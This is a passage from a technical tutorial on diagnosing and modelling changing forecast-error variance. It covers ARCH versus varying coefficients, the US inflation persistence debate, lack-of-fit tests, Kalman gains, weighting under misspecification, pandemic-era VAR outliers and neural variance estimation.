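This is Engle's ARCH model with α₀ = σ² and α₁ = v. The probability density of a whole series is the product of each value's density given the earlier values. If both models start from the same first value, they give every possible series the same density, so no plot, test or measure of fit can distinguish them.

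With σ² = v = 0.5, an error of 2 raises the next variance to 2.5 under either description. In the ARCH version, the noise has become more variable. In the other version, uₜ still has variance 0.5, but the forecaster does not know how much of the last error will carry over. The right forecast distribution is the same in both cases. The difference would matter only to someone who could learn cₜ in advance. If cₜ were 0.7, that person would forecast an error of 1.4, and the remaining uncertainty would have a variance of only 0.5.

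The equivalence depends on the assumptions about cₜ. Suppose cₜ takes only the values 0.71 and −0.71, with equal probability. The conditional mean and variance still match those of ARCH, but after an error of 10, the next error would be close to 7 or −7 and almost never close to zero. This pattern would be visible in a long record. If cₜ persists from one period to the next, past errors help to predict the sign of the next one, which they cannot do under ARCH.

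Bera and Lee (1993), in *Information Matrix Test, Parameter Heterogeneity and ARCH*, showed that the tests for the two models can also coincide. They applied White's information matrix test, which Chesher had interpreted as a test for varying parameters, to a regression with autoregressive errors. One of the statistic's six parts checks whether the autoregressive coefficients vary. If these coefficients average zero and vary independently of one another, this part is identical to Engle's test for ARCH. A significant result is therefore equally good evidence of ARCH and of coefficients that vary around zero.

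The coefficients on different lags may also vary together. With two lags, the variance is then

σ² + v₁eₜ₋₁² + v₂eₜ₋₂² + 2keₜ₋₁eₜ₋₂,

where k is the covariance between the two coefficients. If v₁ = v₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.2, two errors of size 1 add 1.0 to the variance when they have the same sign and only 0.2 when they have opposite signs. Engle's test uses only the squares, so it ignores this difference. Bera and Lee's version adds the products.

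The link to varying coefficients also explains why ARCH invalidates the usual tests for correlated residuals. In the ARCH example with α₀ = α₁ = 0.5, the estimated correlation between neighbouring errors has five times the variance that the usual formula gives. A nominal 5% test would wrongly find correlation in about 38% of large samples. A forecaster who uses correlated residuals as a sign of a wrong mean therefore needs standard errors that allow for changing variance. The information matrix test cannot replace the correlation test, because it does not check the model of the mean. In a working paper that preceded the article, Bera and Lee (1989) explain that it fails to detect ordinary autocorrelation because the coefficient is constant in that case.

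In *Tests for random coefficient variation in vector autoregressive models* (2021), Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana extended the test to vector autoregressions, which predict each of several series from the recent values of all of them. They applied it to American output growth and the gap between the expenditure and income measures of output. They found variation in both the autoregressive coefficients and the variances and covariances of the noise, but no sign that the two varied together.

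Neither finding identifies a cause. Amengual and colleagues note that varying autoregressive coefficients produce ARCH-type noise, so ARCH could account for the first finding. The second finding relies on kurtosis, which is also high when noise has heavy tails and a constant variance. The test for varying coefficients cannot detect an intercept that varies independently of the other parameters. If such an intercept is redrawn every period, it only adds a constant to the noise variance.

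### Is changing variance always missing information?

In the varying-coefficient version, changing variance disappears once the forecaster knows cₜ. This suggests a more general argument:

1. A variance is always relative to an information set.
2. A customer's group, the true value of a badly measured predictor and the value of an omitted variable are all facts that the forecaster lacks.
3. By the law of total variance, lacking such a fact adds to the error variance, and the addition can differ between cases.
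4. Pooled groups, errors in predictors and omitted variables are therefore one cause under three names, and all heteroscedasticity is missing information.

The first three statements are true and show that the three causes work in the same way, but they don't imply the claim about all heteroscedasticity. The law of total variance has another term, the average variance that remains after the forecaster learns the missing fact, and this can also change. If a shop's arrivals are Poisson, with an average of 4 customers in one hour and 100 in another, the forecast errors have variances of 4 and 100 even when the forecaster knows both averages exactly. Under ARCH, the error variance changes from day to day even for a forecaster who knows the coefficients and every past error.

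More information can even create heteroscedasticity. In the wind example, the report helps set the width of the interval but does not remove any noise.

Economic forecasters faced a similar problem in 2020. They knew why the data had become so volatile, but the pandemic still made the future hard to predict. *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020* finds that dropping the extreme observations may be acceptable for estimating a vector autoregression's coefficients, but vastly understates the uncertainty when forecasting.

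Calling the shop's uncertainty missing information, as a defender of the argument might, does not explain why variance differs between cases. Someone who knew every customer's plans would know how many were coming and make no error, but complete information would also remove errors whose variance is constant. That information may also not exist when the forecast is made. Writing an ARCH model with a varying coefficient does not show that there is a real coefficient to measure.

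The argument also leaves out the wrong shape, which a utility can correct with the temperature readings it already has.

In practice, we can best tell the causes apart by asking what added information would remove the changing variance. The table applies this test to examples from earlier sections. For the straight line, the figures are average squared errors, because the line's errors do not average zero at each temperature.

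| Example | Error variance in two situations | What would remove the change | Variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with and without air conditioners, at x = 0 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Knowing who owns one | 1 and 1 |
| Humidity left out, in winter and summer | 1.2 and 2.5 | A humidity gauge | 1 and 1 |
| Uncertain weather forecast of −1 and 2 | 1.03 and 3.28 | The true temperature | 1 and 1 |
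| Survey of 400 and 100 households | 1.25 and 2 | An exact record of the outcome | 1 and 1 |
| Straight line, at x = 1 and 2 | 1 and 3.25 | A better curve, from the same data | 1 and 1 |
| Varying coefficient, after errors of 0 and 2 | 0.5 and 2.5 | The coefficient | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| ARCH, after errors of 0 and 2 | 0.5 and 2.5 | Nothing known in advance | 0.5 and 2.5 |
| Poisson arrivals, with means of 4 and 100 | 4 and 100 | Nothing known in advance | 4 and 100 |

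Finding a variable that removes the changing variance is good evidence about the cause. If the forecaster finds none, the noise itself may be changing, or the forecaster may have missed the relevant variable.

### The dispute over American inflation

American inflation was low and stable in the early 1960s, high and volatile in the 1970s, and low again from the mid-1980s. Some economists attribute these changes to a change in how the Federal Reserve responded to inflation. Others think the shocks to the economy were larger in the 1970s. In a statistical model, the first explanation means that the coefficients changed, and the second means that the noise variance changed.

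Larger noise and greater persistence can both make a series more volatile. A first-order autoregression with coefficient γ = 0.5 and noise variance 1 has a long-run variance of 1.33. Raising the noise variance to 4 increases this to 5.33, and raising γ to 0.9 instead increases it to 5.26. But the two changes lead to very different forecasts. If inflation is 3 points above its mean, the forecast for four quarters ahead is 0.2 points above the mean with γ = 0.5 and 2.0 points above it with γ = 0.9.

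#### Drifting coefficients and the objection

In *Evolving Post-World War II U.S. Inflation Dynamics*, Cogley and Sargent (2002) fitted a vector autoregression to inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate. They let its coefficients drift a little every quarter but kept the variance of the shocks constant. They acknowledged that the constant variance was a limitation and wrote that the model embodied "a prejudice that monetary policy changed systematically". They found that a rise in inflation took much longer to fade in the 1970s than before or after.

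The economists Christopher Sims and James Stock both objected that the shock variance had changed as well. According to *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (2023), Sims warned that ignoring this could make constant coefficients appear to vary. Stock, in *Comment*, argued that the model confused persistence with volatility. Cogley and Sargent's measure of persistence was the spectrum of inflation at frequency zero, which for a first-order autoregression is proportional to

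σ²/(1 − γ)².

If the shock variance σ² doubles, this measure doubles too, even if γ has not changed.

Stock instead measured persistence by the largest root of an autoregression, which equals γ when there is one lag. A root of 1 means that shocks never die out. In successive 12-year windows of quarterly inflation from 1959 to 2000, the 90% confidence interval for the root included 1 in almost every one. The estimated root was also nearly uncorrelated with the average level of inflation. Stock concluded that persistence had been high and roughly constant. But each window had only 48 observations, so the estimates were noisy and a moderate change would have been easy to miss.

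Stock also tested for a break in an autoregression with five lags and found none at the 10% level. With consumer prices, which Cogley and Sargent had used, and different numbers of lags, the test could show a break in 1981 that was significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level.

#### A model with both kinds of change

Cogley and Sargent (2003), in *Drifts and Volatilities*, which a journal published in 2005, responded with a model in which both the coefficients and the shock variances could drift. They used the same data as before, covering 1948 to 2000. They also divided the old measure of persistence by the variance of inflation. For a first-order autoregression, the result is proportional to

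(1 + γ)/(1 − γ),

which does not contain σ².

The variances of shocks to inflation and the interest rate jumped between 1979 and 1981 and then fell back, and the standard deviation of unemployment shocks fell by about 40% in the early 1980s. But the coefficients still drifted. Inflation had almost no persistence in the early 1960s, whereas in the 1970s it was about as persistent as an autoregression with a coefficient between 0.85 and 0.97. The model's estimate of core inflation, the level at which inflation would eventually settle if the coefficients stopped changing, rose from about 1.5% in the early 1960s to 8% in the late 1970s.

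These estimates are imprecise. The main error band for core inflation at the end of the 1970s ran from 2% to 14%. Although the model allowed all 21 of its coefficients to drift, three combinations of them accounted for about 95% of the drift.

Earlier researchers had tested for changing coefficients and found none. Cogley and Sargent asked how often such tests would detect the drift they had estimated. They simulated 10,000 series from their model and applied each test at the 5% level.

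| Test of constant coefficients | Detection rate, inflation equation | Detection rate, whole model | Result on the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange multiplier test for a break | 11% | 25% | No rejection |
| Nyblom–Hansen test for gradual drift | 9% | 23% | No rejection |
| Wald test for a break | 71% | 30% | Rejects at 1% for inflation and 5% for the whole model |

The earlier failures to find drift are therefore weak evidence against it. The one test with a good chance of detecting it in the inflation equation did reject constant coefficients. But the simulations assumed that the estimated drift was real, so they cannot show that it was. Changing variance can also make such tests reject too often, and Cogley and Sargent do not report how often the Wald test rejects when only the variance changes.

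#### Why changes in variance are easier to detect

A simpler example shows why variance is easier to estimate than systematic movement. Suppose a series rises by an unknown average amount each year, plus random shocks with a standard deviation of σ per year. After 40 years, the standard error of the average rise is σ/√40, or about 0.16σ. Recording the series more often does not reduce this error, because the estimate depends only on the first and last values. If the shocks are normal and independent, the standard error of the variance, as a share of the variance, is √(2/n) for n observations. Over the same 40 years, that is about 11% with quarterly data and 6% with monthly data.

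Cogley and Sargent make the same point about autoregressions. Changes in coefficients are harder to detect than changes in variance, so detecting only a change in variance does not rule out a change in coefficients.

#### Variances only

In *Were There Regime Switches in U.S. Monetary Policy?*, Sims and Zha (2005) used a model that switches between a few unobserved regimes. In some versions every coefficient could change, while in others only the monetary policy rule or only the shock variances could. They compared the versions using data from 1959 onwards and a Bayesian measure of fit that penalises unnecessary parameters. In the best-fitting version, only the shock variances changed, and no other version fitted nearly as well.

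In the best version with changing coefficients, the only ones that changed were those in the policy rule. Sims and Zha used this version to simulate 1961–87 with the shocks estimated for those years but the policy rule that the model associated mainly with Alan Greenspan's later chairmanship of the Federal Reserve. Simulated inflation rose and fell almost exactly as actual inflation had. Policy did have an effect in the model, though. When they doubled the Greenspan rule's response to inflation, simulated inflation was much lower in the 1970s and early 1980s, but output grew considerably more slowly.

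These results are strong evidence that a model needs changing variances, but weaker evidence that the coefficients were constant. In Cogley and Sargent's model the coefficients drift gradually along a few directions, while in Sims and Zha's they jump between regimes. A model with sudden jumps may detect gradual drift poorly.

#### Later evidence

Later studies do not agree. *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* reports that Chan and Eisenstat (2018) used models in which the coefficients drift gradually and found results similar to those of Sims and Zha. This partly answers the objection that Sims and Zha considered only jumps.

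By contrast, Cogley, Primiceri and Sargent, in *Inflation-Gap Persistence in the U.S.*, allowed both kinds of drift and removed the slow-moving trend from inflation. The persistence of the remainder rose until the early 1980s and then fell. *A unified theory for ARMA models with varying coefficients* (2021) also found changes in the average level, persistence and shock variance of inflation. In its estimates, the standard deviation of the shocks fell only from 2.30 in 1976–86 to 2.16 over the following three decades.

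QuantEcon's *Drifts and Volatilities*, an online lecture with computer code, checked Cogley and Sargent's calculations by re-estimating their model on the same data. It again found that both the coefficients and the variances had drifted, but some results were less certain. The probability that the Federal Reserve responded more strongly to inflation in 1985 than in 1975 was 74%, compared with 92% in the original paper.

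QuantEcon's estimates also suggest that core inflation began to fall before the overall shock variance did. Core inflation peaked in 1979 and was halfway through its fall about a year later. The shock variance peaked at the end of 1980 and was not halfway through its fall, on a logarithmic scale, until 1984. Smaller shocks are therefore unlikely to explain why core inflation began to fall.

The evidence for changing shock variances is much stronger than the evidence for changing coefficients, and estimates of any change in the coefficients depend heavily on the model. Economists cannot collect more quarterly observations from the 1970s, but forecasters in other fields can often collect data that would settle this kind of question.

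### Repeated readings

If a forecaster has several outcomes at exactly the same predictor value, the spread among them, called pure error, does not depend on the fitted curve. Lack of fit is the distance between the average outcome at each predictor value and the fitted curve. If the curve is right, these distances should be no larger than pure error would produce.

Suppose there are n outcomes at k different predictor values, with nᵢ of them at value i, and the model has p coefficients. Let ȳᵢ be the average outcome at value i and fᵢ the fitted value. The test statistic is

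F = [Σnᵢ(ȳᵢ − fᵢ)²/(k − p)] / [Σ(yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)²/(n − k)],

where yᵢⱼ is the jth outcome at value i. If the model has the right shape and the noise is normal with constant variance, F averages close to 1 in large samples and follows an F distribution with k − p and n − k degrees of freedom.

For example, suppose a utility records demand on three days at each of three temperatures and fits a straight line.

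| Temperature | Demand on three days | Average | Straight line | Average squared residual | Variance of the three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.17 | 1.11 | 1 |
| 0 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.83 | 2.44 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.83 | 1.11 | 1 |

The three outcomes have the same variance at each temperature, although the squared residuals make demand look more than twice as variable at 0 as at the other temperatures. The sum of squares is 8 for lack of fit, with 1 degree of freedom, and 6 for pure error, with 6 degrees of freedom. F is therefore 8, above the 5% critical value of 5.99, so the utility should reject the straight line.

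The lack-of-fit test requires the repeated outcomes to be independent. Suppose the line is right, but the utility takes all three readings for each temperature on the same day. If the noise has a variance of 1 between days and 0.1 between readings on the same day, the lack-of-fit mean square will average 3.1 and the pure-error mean square 0.1. F will usually be large, and the utility will wrongly reject the line.

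Pure error also includes everything that differs between the repeated cases, such as humidity or the type of customer. A small F therefore does not show that the model has every useful predictor.

Repeated outcomes can also show whether the variance itself changes, but this takes more data. With three outcomes at each of two temperatures, the larger sample variance must be at least 19 times the smaller to be significant at the 5% level, even if the forecaster specified in advance which one should be larger. If one true variance is three times the other, about 22 outcomes at each temperature give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

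Exact repeats are rare in time series, so forecasters may have to group similar temperatures. If the groups are too wide, temperature differences within them will add to the variation in demand and make the estimate of pure error too large.

#### Measuring the same thing twice

Repeating a measurement of a single day's temperature lets us estimate the variance of the measurement error. If two thermometers have independent errors, each with variance δ², the difference between their readings has variance 2δ². So if the difference has a variance of 0.5, each thermometer has an error variance of 0.25.

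Any error that the thermometers share cancels out of the difference. If both stand in the sun and read too high on bright days, they will agree closely and appear more accurate than they are. The true temperature must also stay the same between the two readings.

### Later releases of the data

Later releases of an official statistic can reveal measurement errors in the first one, as in Kapetanios and Yates's work on British data. To check whether these errors explain a change in the variance of forecast errors, a forecaster can compare the same forecasts with both first and revised figures. Suppose the forecast errors have a variance of 1.25 in one period and 2 in another when measured against first releases, but 1 in both periods when measured against fully revised figures. The changing quality of the first releases then explains the difference. If the noise in the process itself had changed,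 the variances would still differ when measured against the revised figures.

This comparison needs an archive of the original forecasts. Recalculating them with revised data would change the predictors as well as the outcomes, so the forecaster could not tell which change mattered.

Revisions can also mislead. An agency may change the definition of what it measures, so the new figure differs from the old one even though neither is wrong. If early releases miss part of the true variation, as Nalewaik argued they do for American output, forecast errors can be larger when measured against more accurate figures.

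### Group labels

If pooling causes the changing variance, fitting each group separately should remove it, as in the air-conditioner example.

The labels must not come from the outcomes they are meant to explain. Suppose all customers are alike, demand is normal with variance 1, and an analyst labels customers whose demand is above average on a given day "heavy users" and the rest "light users". The variance within each group is then 0.36, so the labels appear to explain 64% of the variance, although they do not help predict the next day's demand. The analyst can avoid this by forming the groups from one year's data and testing them on the next year's. Labels from an independent source, such as a register of factories, are safer still.

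### A new predictor

A forecaster who suspects an omitted variable can measure it, add it to the model and see whether the variance still changes.

A poor measurement gives a less clear answer. In the humidity example, if humidity is normally distributed, a gauge whose error has variance 0.5 reduces the forecast error variance from 1.2 to 1.14 in winter and from 2.5 to 1.38 in summer. Most of the seasonal difference disappears, but a forecaster who believed the gauge was perfect might attribute the rest to changing noise.

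The new variable must also be available when the forecast is made, and it must not be a result of the errors it appears to explain. Same-day trading volume is not available in time and may be a result of the errors.

Testing many variables raises the chance of a false positive. If a forecaster tests 20 irrelevant and independent variables at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant. The forecaster should check any variable found this way on new data.

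### More training data

If the process is stable and the model stays the same, more training data shrink only estimation error, so we can measure that error by fitting the model to samples of different sizes. Estimation error usually adds an amount roughly proportional to 1/n to the average squared forecast error. If E(n) is the average squared error after training on n days, the limit with unlimited data is about

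2E(2n) − E(n).

For example, if the average squared error is 1.4 after 100 days and 1.2 after 200, the limit is about 1.0. Estimation error then accounts for 0.4 of the original 1.4.

The forecaster can make this calculation separately for hot and mild days. If the difference disappears in the limit, estimation error caused it. If a difference remains, it could come from noise, a wrong curve, an omitted variable or any of the other causes.

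The samples must be large enough for the 1/n rule to hold. The forecaster also needs enough new days to measure both averages accurately, because the formula doubles one of them, along with its error.

A longer record can also make forecasts worse if the older data come from a time when the coefficients were different. By Cogley and Sargent's estimates, someone forecasting inflation in the late 1970s who added data from the early 1960s would have underestimated how persistent inflation had become.

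## Choosing a noise model

It is safer to model the variance last, because a flexible variance model can fit almost any pattern in the squared errors, whatever caused it. If a forecaster starts with one, it will fit the effects of bad records, a wrong curve and unlike groups along with any real change in the noise. The intervals may then have the right coverage, but they will be wider than necessary and have the wrong centre.

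### An order of work

1. Check how the data were recorded. Every later step uses these records, and a flexible curve will bend towards bad ones.
2. Repair the model of the mean. Any gap between the fitted and true means adds its square to the average squared error, so estimates of the variance are too high until the gap is small.
3. Look for groups that differ. This comes after the mean because a wrong curve can create false groups. If a straight line fails on hot days, customers in hot districts will have the largest residuals even if they respond to heat exactly as everyone else does.
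4. Re-examine the errors on data that played no part in the first three steps. The repairs tend to make residuals smaller than future errors will be.
5. Model whatever change in the variance remains.

A later step can send the forecaster back to an earlier one. Two groups may need different curves, for example.

Suppose a utility uses one straight line in temperature to forecast each customer's daily demand. The average squared error is 1.25 on mild days (x = 0) and 6.25 on hot days (x = 2). The utility first checks its records and finds that the metering system overloads on hot days and gets 2% of readings wrong by 10 units, too high as often as too low. This adds 0.02 × 10² = 2 to the average squared error on those days. The meters' memory holds the correct figures. Next, the utility replaces the line with a curve, and then fits customers with and without air conditioners separately.

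| After this step | Average squared error at x = 0 | Average squared error at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Correcting the records | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| Fitting a curve | 1 | 2 |
| Separating the two groups | 1 | 1 |

On a year of data the utility had set aside, the average squared error is again about 1 at both temperatures. But large errors tend to follow large errors, and squared errors one day apart have a correlation of about 0.5. The utility therefore fits an ARCH model with α₀ = α₁ = 0.5. The model's 95% interval is ±1.4 after an error of zero and ±3.1 after an error of 2. A constant interval of ±1.96 would contain only 78% of outcomes after an error of 2.

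If the utility had instead started with a variance that depends on temperature, its interval on hot days would have been ±4.9, but its forecasts for owners of air conditioners would still have been 2.5 too low on those days.

### The risk of overfitting

Someone who keeps repairing a model until the residuals look like pure noise may end up fitting the noise. *A Note on Parameter Estimation for Misspecified Regression Models with Heteroskedastic Errors* (Long, 2017) gives an example from astronomy. Some stars brighten and fade in a regular cycle, and astronomers estimate its length by fitting sine waves to brightness measurements. With 40 equally weighted measurements per star, a combination of three waves found the right cycle length for 92% of stars and a single wave for 79%. With only 10 measurements per star, the three-wave model had to estimate eight parameters from ten points, and it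 succeeded for 3% of stars, compared with 16% for the single wave.

One safeguard is a penalty for complexity. For normal errors with constant variance, the Akaike information criterion is, apart from a constant,

n log(s²) + 2k,

where n is the number of observations, s² the average squared residual and k the number of parameters. The forecaster prefers the model with the lowest value. With 100 observations, an extra coefficient has to reduce s² by about 2% to be worth adding. In the demand example with a single type of customer, adding the curve reduces s² from 1.5 to 1, which lowers the first term by 41 and easily justifies one more coefficient.

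The penalty is not enough by itself, because an irrelevant term overcomes it about 16% of the time and a forecaster may try many terms. The forecaster should also hold back two later periods of data, one for choosing between models and the other, used only once, for measuring the accuracy of the final choice. A change that corrects a real fault in the model should usually reduce the errors in both periods.

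Some repairs carry little risk of overfitting. Using a meter's memory to correct a reading adds no coefficient to the model, and a register of air conditioners does not depend on the residuals.

A good score on the criterion also does not show that a model is true or useful, as Fernández-Palacios and colleagues point out in their study of safety stock. When they fitted Weibull, Cauchy and lognormal distributions to forecast errors, the stock needed to meet the service target was often far beyond the range that past errors could support, so they excluded those distributions.

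### Matching the model to the cause

| Cause | Suitable model | Extra information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong shape or omitted variable | Better model of the mean | For an omitted variable, a record of it |
| Measurement error | State-space model with a measurement variance for each date | Sample sizes, repeated readings or past revisions |
| Pooled groups | A variance for each group, or a mixture | Group labels, or enough data to infer the groups |
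| Changing noise | Variance that depends on level or season, GARCH or stochastic volatility | None beyond the past data |

#### Measurement error

A state-space model separates the true level of a series from the record of it. In the simplest version,

recorded figure = level + measurement error, with variance Rₜ,

level = previous level + random change, with variance Q.

Each date has its own Rₜ, so the model can allow for a month with a small survey or for a first release that the agency will later revise.

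Let P be the variance of the forecaster's error about the level just before a new figure arrives. The error in forecasting that figure has variance P + R. The Kalman filter, the standard way to update such a model, then moves the estimate of the level towards the new figure by a fraction called the gain:

K = P/(P + R).

Suppose the forecast was 100 and the new figure is 105. The table shows two situations in which the forecast error has the same variance.

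| P | R | Variance of forecast error | Gain | New estimate of the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 | 101 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 104 |

In the first situation, the forecaster already knew the level well and the new figure is poor, so the forecaster should move the estimate only 0.2 of the way towards that figure. In the second, the forecaster knew little about the level and the new figure is accurate.

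After the update, the error in the estimated level has variance (1 − K)²P + K²R. With the right gain, this is 0.8 in both situations. If the forecaster confuses the two situations and uses the other gain, the variance is 2.6. When P = 1 and R = 4, ignoring the new figure would be better, since the variance would stay at 1.

A GARCH model fitted to the forecast errors cannot prevent this mistake. It could correctly estimate the variance as 5 in both situations, but the gain depends on how that 5 divides between P and R. If the variances stayed constant, a wrong gain would leave the forecast errors correlated, and the forecaster could eventually use a long record of them to find the right gain. When the quality of the data changes suddenly, the forecaster has no such record. Suppose P is 1 when an agency cuts its survey from 400 households to 100, which raises R from 0.25 to 1. The gain should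 fall from 0.8 to 0.5 at once, and a forecaster who knows the sample sizes can make that change before seeing any errors from the smaller survey.

#### Pooled groups

If the forecaster knows which group each case belongs to, the simplest remedy is to estimate a separate mean and variance for each group. If not, a mixture model gives each possible group a probability and averages the groups' distributions, weighted by those probabilities.

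In the earlier example with 90% households and 10% factories, the 95% interval from a single normal distribution contained the demand of only 27% of factories. If demand is normal within each group, a mixture of the two distributions gives an interval from 6.2 to 22.0, which contains the demand of 97% of households, 75% of factories and 95% of all customers.

#### Changing noise

The choice of noise model should depend on what the variance changes with. If it changes with the level of the series or the time of day, the forecaster can model it as a function of that variable. If it depends on the size of recent errors, GARCH is a natural choice. A stochastic volatility model suits a variance that also has random shocks of its own, but it is harder to fit.

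### When the cause cannot be repaired

Sometimes the forecaster knows the likely cause of the changing variance but cannot remove it. A utility, for example, may have no humidity gauge and no way to measure last summer's humidity. An approximate variance model is still worth using if the pattern in the errors is likely to continue.

When the utility's model left out humidity, its error variance was 1.2 in winter and 2.5 in summer. If the utility uses the average, 1.85, all year, its 95% intervals will contain demand on 98.5% of winter days but only 91% of summer days. If it uses a different variance for each season, the intervals will be ±2.1 in winter and ±3.1 in summer, and both will contain demand on 95% of days. The seasonal variance is only a substitute for measuring humidity, so it will be wrong in an unusual summer. If humidity varied much less than normal, for example, the summer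 intervals would be too wide.

The same reasoning applies to a faulty mean that the forecaster cannot change, for example because another company supplies the forecasts. Wider intervals on hot days contain demand more often than a constant interval does, although they do not correct the centre of a straight-line forecast. Engle similarly viewed ARCH as an approximation.

### Weighting data when the mean is wrong

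A forecaster can also use an estimate of the variance to weight the observations in least squares, giving each one a weight of 1/s², where s² is its error variance. This weighting gives the most precise estimates when the model of the mean is right, but Long showed that it can do worse than equal weighting when that model is wrong.

A very accurate measurement lies close to the true curve, but the true curve may be far from the fitted line at that point. If a few accurate measurements have nearly all the weight, the line will pass close to them and miss the general trend. When s² is unrelated to the predictors, the best weight is

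1/(s² + D),

where D measures how far the true curve departs from the best straight line. For a line through the origin, D is the average squared gap between the two, giving more importance to points with large x. If D is zero, the formula reduces to 1/s². If D is much larger than every s², the weights are almost equal.

For example, suppose a tenth of the measurements have error variance 0.01 and the rest have error variance 1. The table gives the variance of the estimated slope, divided by its variance with equal weights and a total error variance of 1.

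| Weights | Line is right (D = 0) | Line is wrong (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 1/s² | 0.09 | 8.52 |
| 1/(s² + D) | 0.09 | 1.82 |

Weighting each point by 1/s² gives the accurate tenth of the data 92% of the total weight. Compared with equal weights, this makes the slope ten times as precise if the line is the right model, but less than a quarter as precise if it is wrong.

Long found the same ranking in a simulation that fitted a straight line to y = x². Equal weights beat 1/s², and estimated versions of the improved weights beat both. However, the improved weights made the precision of the estimates harder to judge. When the measurement variances were known, nominal 95% confidence regions contained the true coefficients in only 81% to 84% of samples with the improved weights, compared with 94% to 96% for equal weights and 39% to 54% for 1/s².

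The forecaster does not always need to know s². If the measurements fall into groups, each with its own variance, the average squared residual in a group estimates s² + D, and the forecaster can base the weights on that average. Long's version gives more importance to residuals at points with more influence on the coefficients.

The theory no longer holds if the variance depends on the predictor. In a second simulation, measurements were most accurate at low x and least accurate at high x. The 1/s² weights then gave estimates that varied little from sample to sample but, unlike those from equal weights, were far from the best line.

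Real data gave similar results. Long took 238 well-observed stars with known cycle lengths and kept only some of the measurements of each. With 30 measurements per star, fitting a single sine wave gave the right cycle length for 64% of the stars with weights of 1/s², 78% with equal weights and 79% with the improved weights. Long suggests that the improved weights did little better than equal weights because a sine wave fits these stars badly. When the fit is bad, D is large and the best weights are nearly equal.

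### The pandemic data of 2020

In April 2020, American unemployment rose by about 10 percentage points to 14.7%, roughly a hundred times its typical monthly change. Forecasters could not learn from earlier data how to model such a change, so they had to decide how much the pandemic months should affect their models' coefficients and how long the extra volatility would last.

*How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020*, a working paper by Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri, uses the known date of the shock. In each affected month, it multiplies the standard deviation of every variable's noise by the same factor. The estimated factors were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. April therefore gets about 1/4,900 (1/70²) of the weight of an ordinary month when the coefficients are estimated. When Lenza and Primiceri treated the three months as ordinary data, the model's estimated responses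 to a rise in unemployment became explosive.

After May, the factor declines towards 1. Lenza and Primiceri started by assuming that the excess over 1 would shrink by about 20% a month, which leaves the factor at 16 in June 2020 and about 2.3 in May 2021. Their data ended in May 2020, so they could not test this assumption, and the width of their forecast intervals depended heavily on it.

The working paper objected that dropping the three months vastly understates uncertainty. The published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022), says more cautiously that doing so "may underestimate uncertainty". The working paper compared the intervals with one another but did not test them against later outcomes.

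Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, agreed that the extreme months were temporary outliers. They objected to the standard stochastic volatility model, in which any rise in the variance is expected to last. They added outliers that last one month, giving each variable a small chance each month of having a standard deviation 2 to 20 times as large. Their preferred version also has fat-tailed noise, which produces more frequent but smaller outliers. Unlike Lenza and Primiceri's model, it does not require the forecaster to specify when the outliers occurred.

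The estimates for payroll employment growth show the difference. In the standard model, the estimated volatility rose from below 10 before the pandemic to nearly 60 in April. It was still near 20 in September, and the model projected it to stay there. In the preferred model, volatility jumped to about 90 in April, but the lasting part never rose above about 12, so its forecast intervals were much narrower.

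The two models' central forecasts were similar. Using data up to April, the standard model forecast that employment would fall at an annual rate of 17.8% in May, and the preferred model forecast 20.1%. A model with constant variance forecast a fall of 136%, which is impossible if read literally. Employment rose in May, so all three forecasts were in the wrong direction. A better noise model made the forecast errors smaller but could not predict that businesses would reopen.

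Carriero and colleagues compared the models by the probability density each gave to the next month's data. Between March 2020 and February 2021, the version with outliers but normal noise did best, followed by their preferred version. Nearly all of this advantage came from March to June 2020. In the calm years from 1985 to 2007, the standard model did best.

Allowing for brief outliers also helped somewhat before the pandemic. For 1975–2017, the preferred model's point forecasts were about as accurate as the standard model's. Its forecast distributions were 2% to 6% more accurate at 12 months ahead and up to 15% more accurate at 24 months, as measured by the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome.

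They also tried treating outliers as missing data, which is equivalent to assuming that those figures have infinite measurement variance, so the filter's gain is zero. But the fall in employment was real, and forecasts from this model were often too confident. Over the pandemic year, it fitted the data far worse than the standard model.

Neither study establishes how long the extra volatility lasted. Carriero and colleagues considered the pandemic period too short to compare average forecast accuracy. They also tried an outlier factor shared by all variables, which is closer to Lenza and Primiceri's approach, and found no advantage. But that factor's effect lasted only a month at a time, so the test does not rule out a gradual decline in volatility. A model that allows both brief and lasting changes is safer for a forecaster who cannot tell in advance whether a shock will last.

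### Neural networks that estimate the variance

Many neural forecasters produce two outputs for each input x, a mean f and a variance h, and learn both at once. Training usually minimises the average of

½ log h + (y − f)²/(2h).

The first term penalises a large variance and the second penalises errors that are large relative to the variance. Suppose the noise has variance σ² and the network's mean is wrong by b. The average squared error at x is then σ² + b², and the value of h that minimises the formula is

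h = σ² + b².

The network therefore reports its own misfit as noise.

Estimating the variance can also slow down learning of the mean. Each observation pulls the predicted mean towards it in proportion to (y − f)/h. In the straight-line demand forecast at x = 2, where σ² = 1 and b = 1.5, raising h from 1 to 3.25 reduces the average loss from 1.63 to 1.09. Correcting the mean instead would reduce it to 0.5, so the network can get nearly half of the improvement by raising h alone. The pull towards the right mean is then only 31% as strong as it was at h = 1.

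Giving high-variance observations less influence on the mean is useful when the variance is real. Wang and colleagues designed their forecaster, which carries a summary of recent volatility into the future, to do this. They show that in a simplified case with known variances, this amounts to the efficient weighting, 1/s². Long's results show that this weighting can be harmful when the mean is wrong.

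Earlier researchers had found problems with learning the mean and variance together. Seitzer and colleagues (2022) proposed multiplying each observation's loss by a power of its estimated variance, which makes training more stable. With their recommended power, the pull becomes (y − f)/√h, which is 55% of its original strength in the example instead of 31%. Stirn and colleagues (2023) found that estimating the variance made the mean less accurate in four neural networks, none of which forecast time series.

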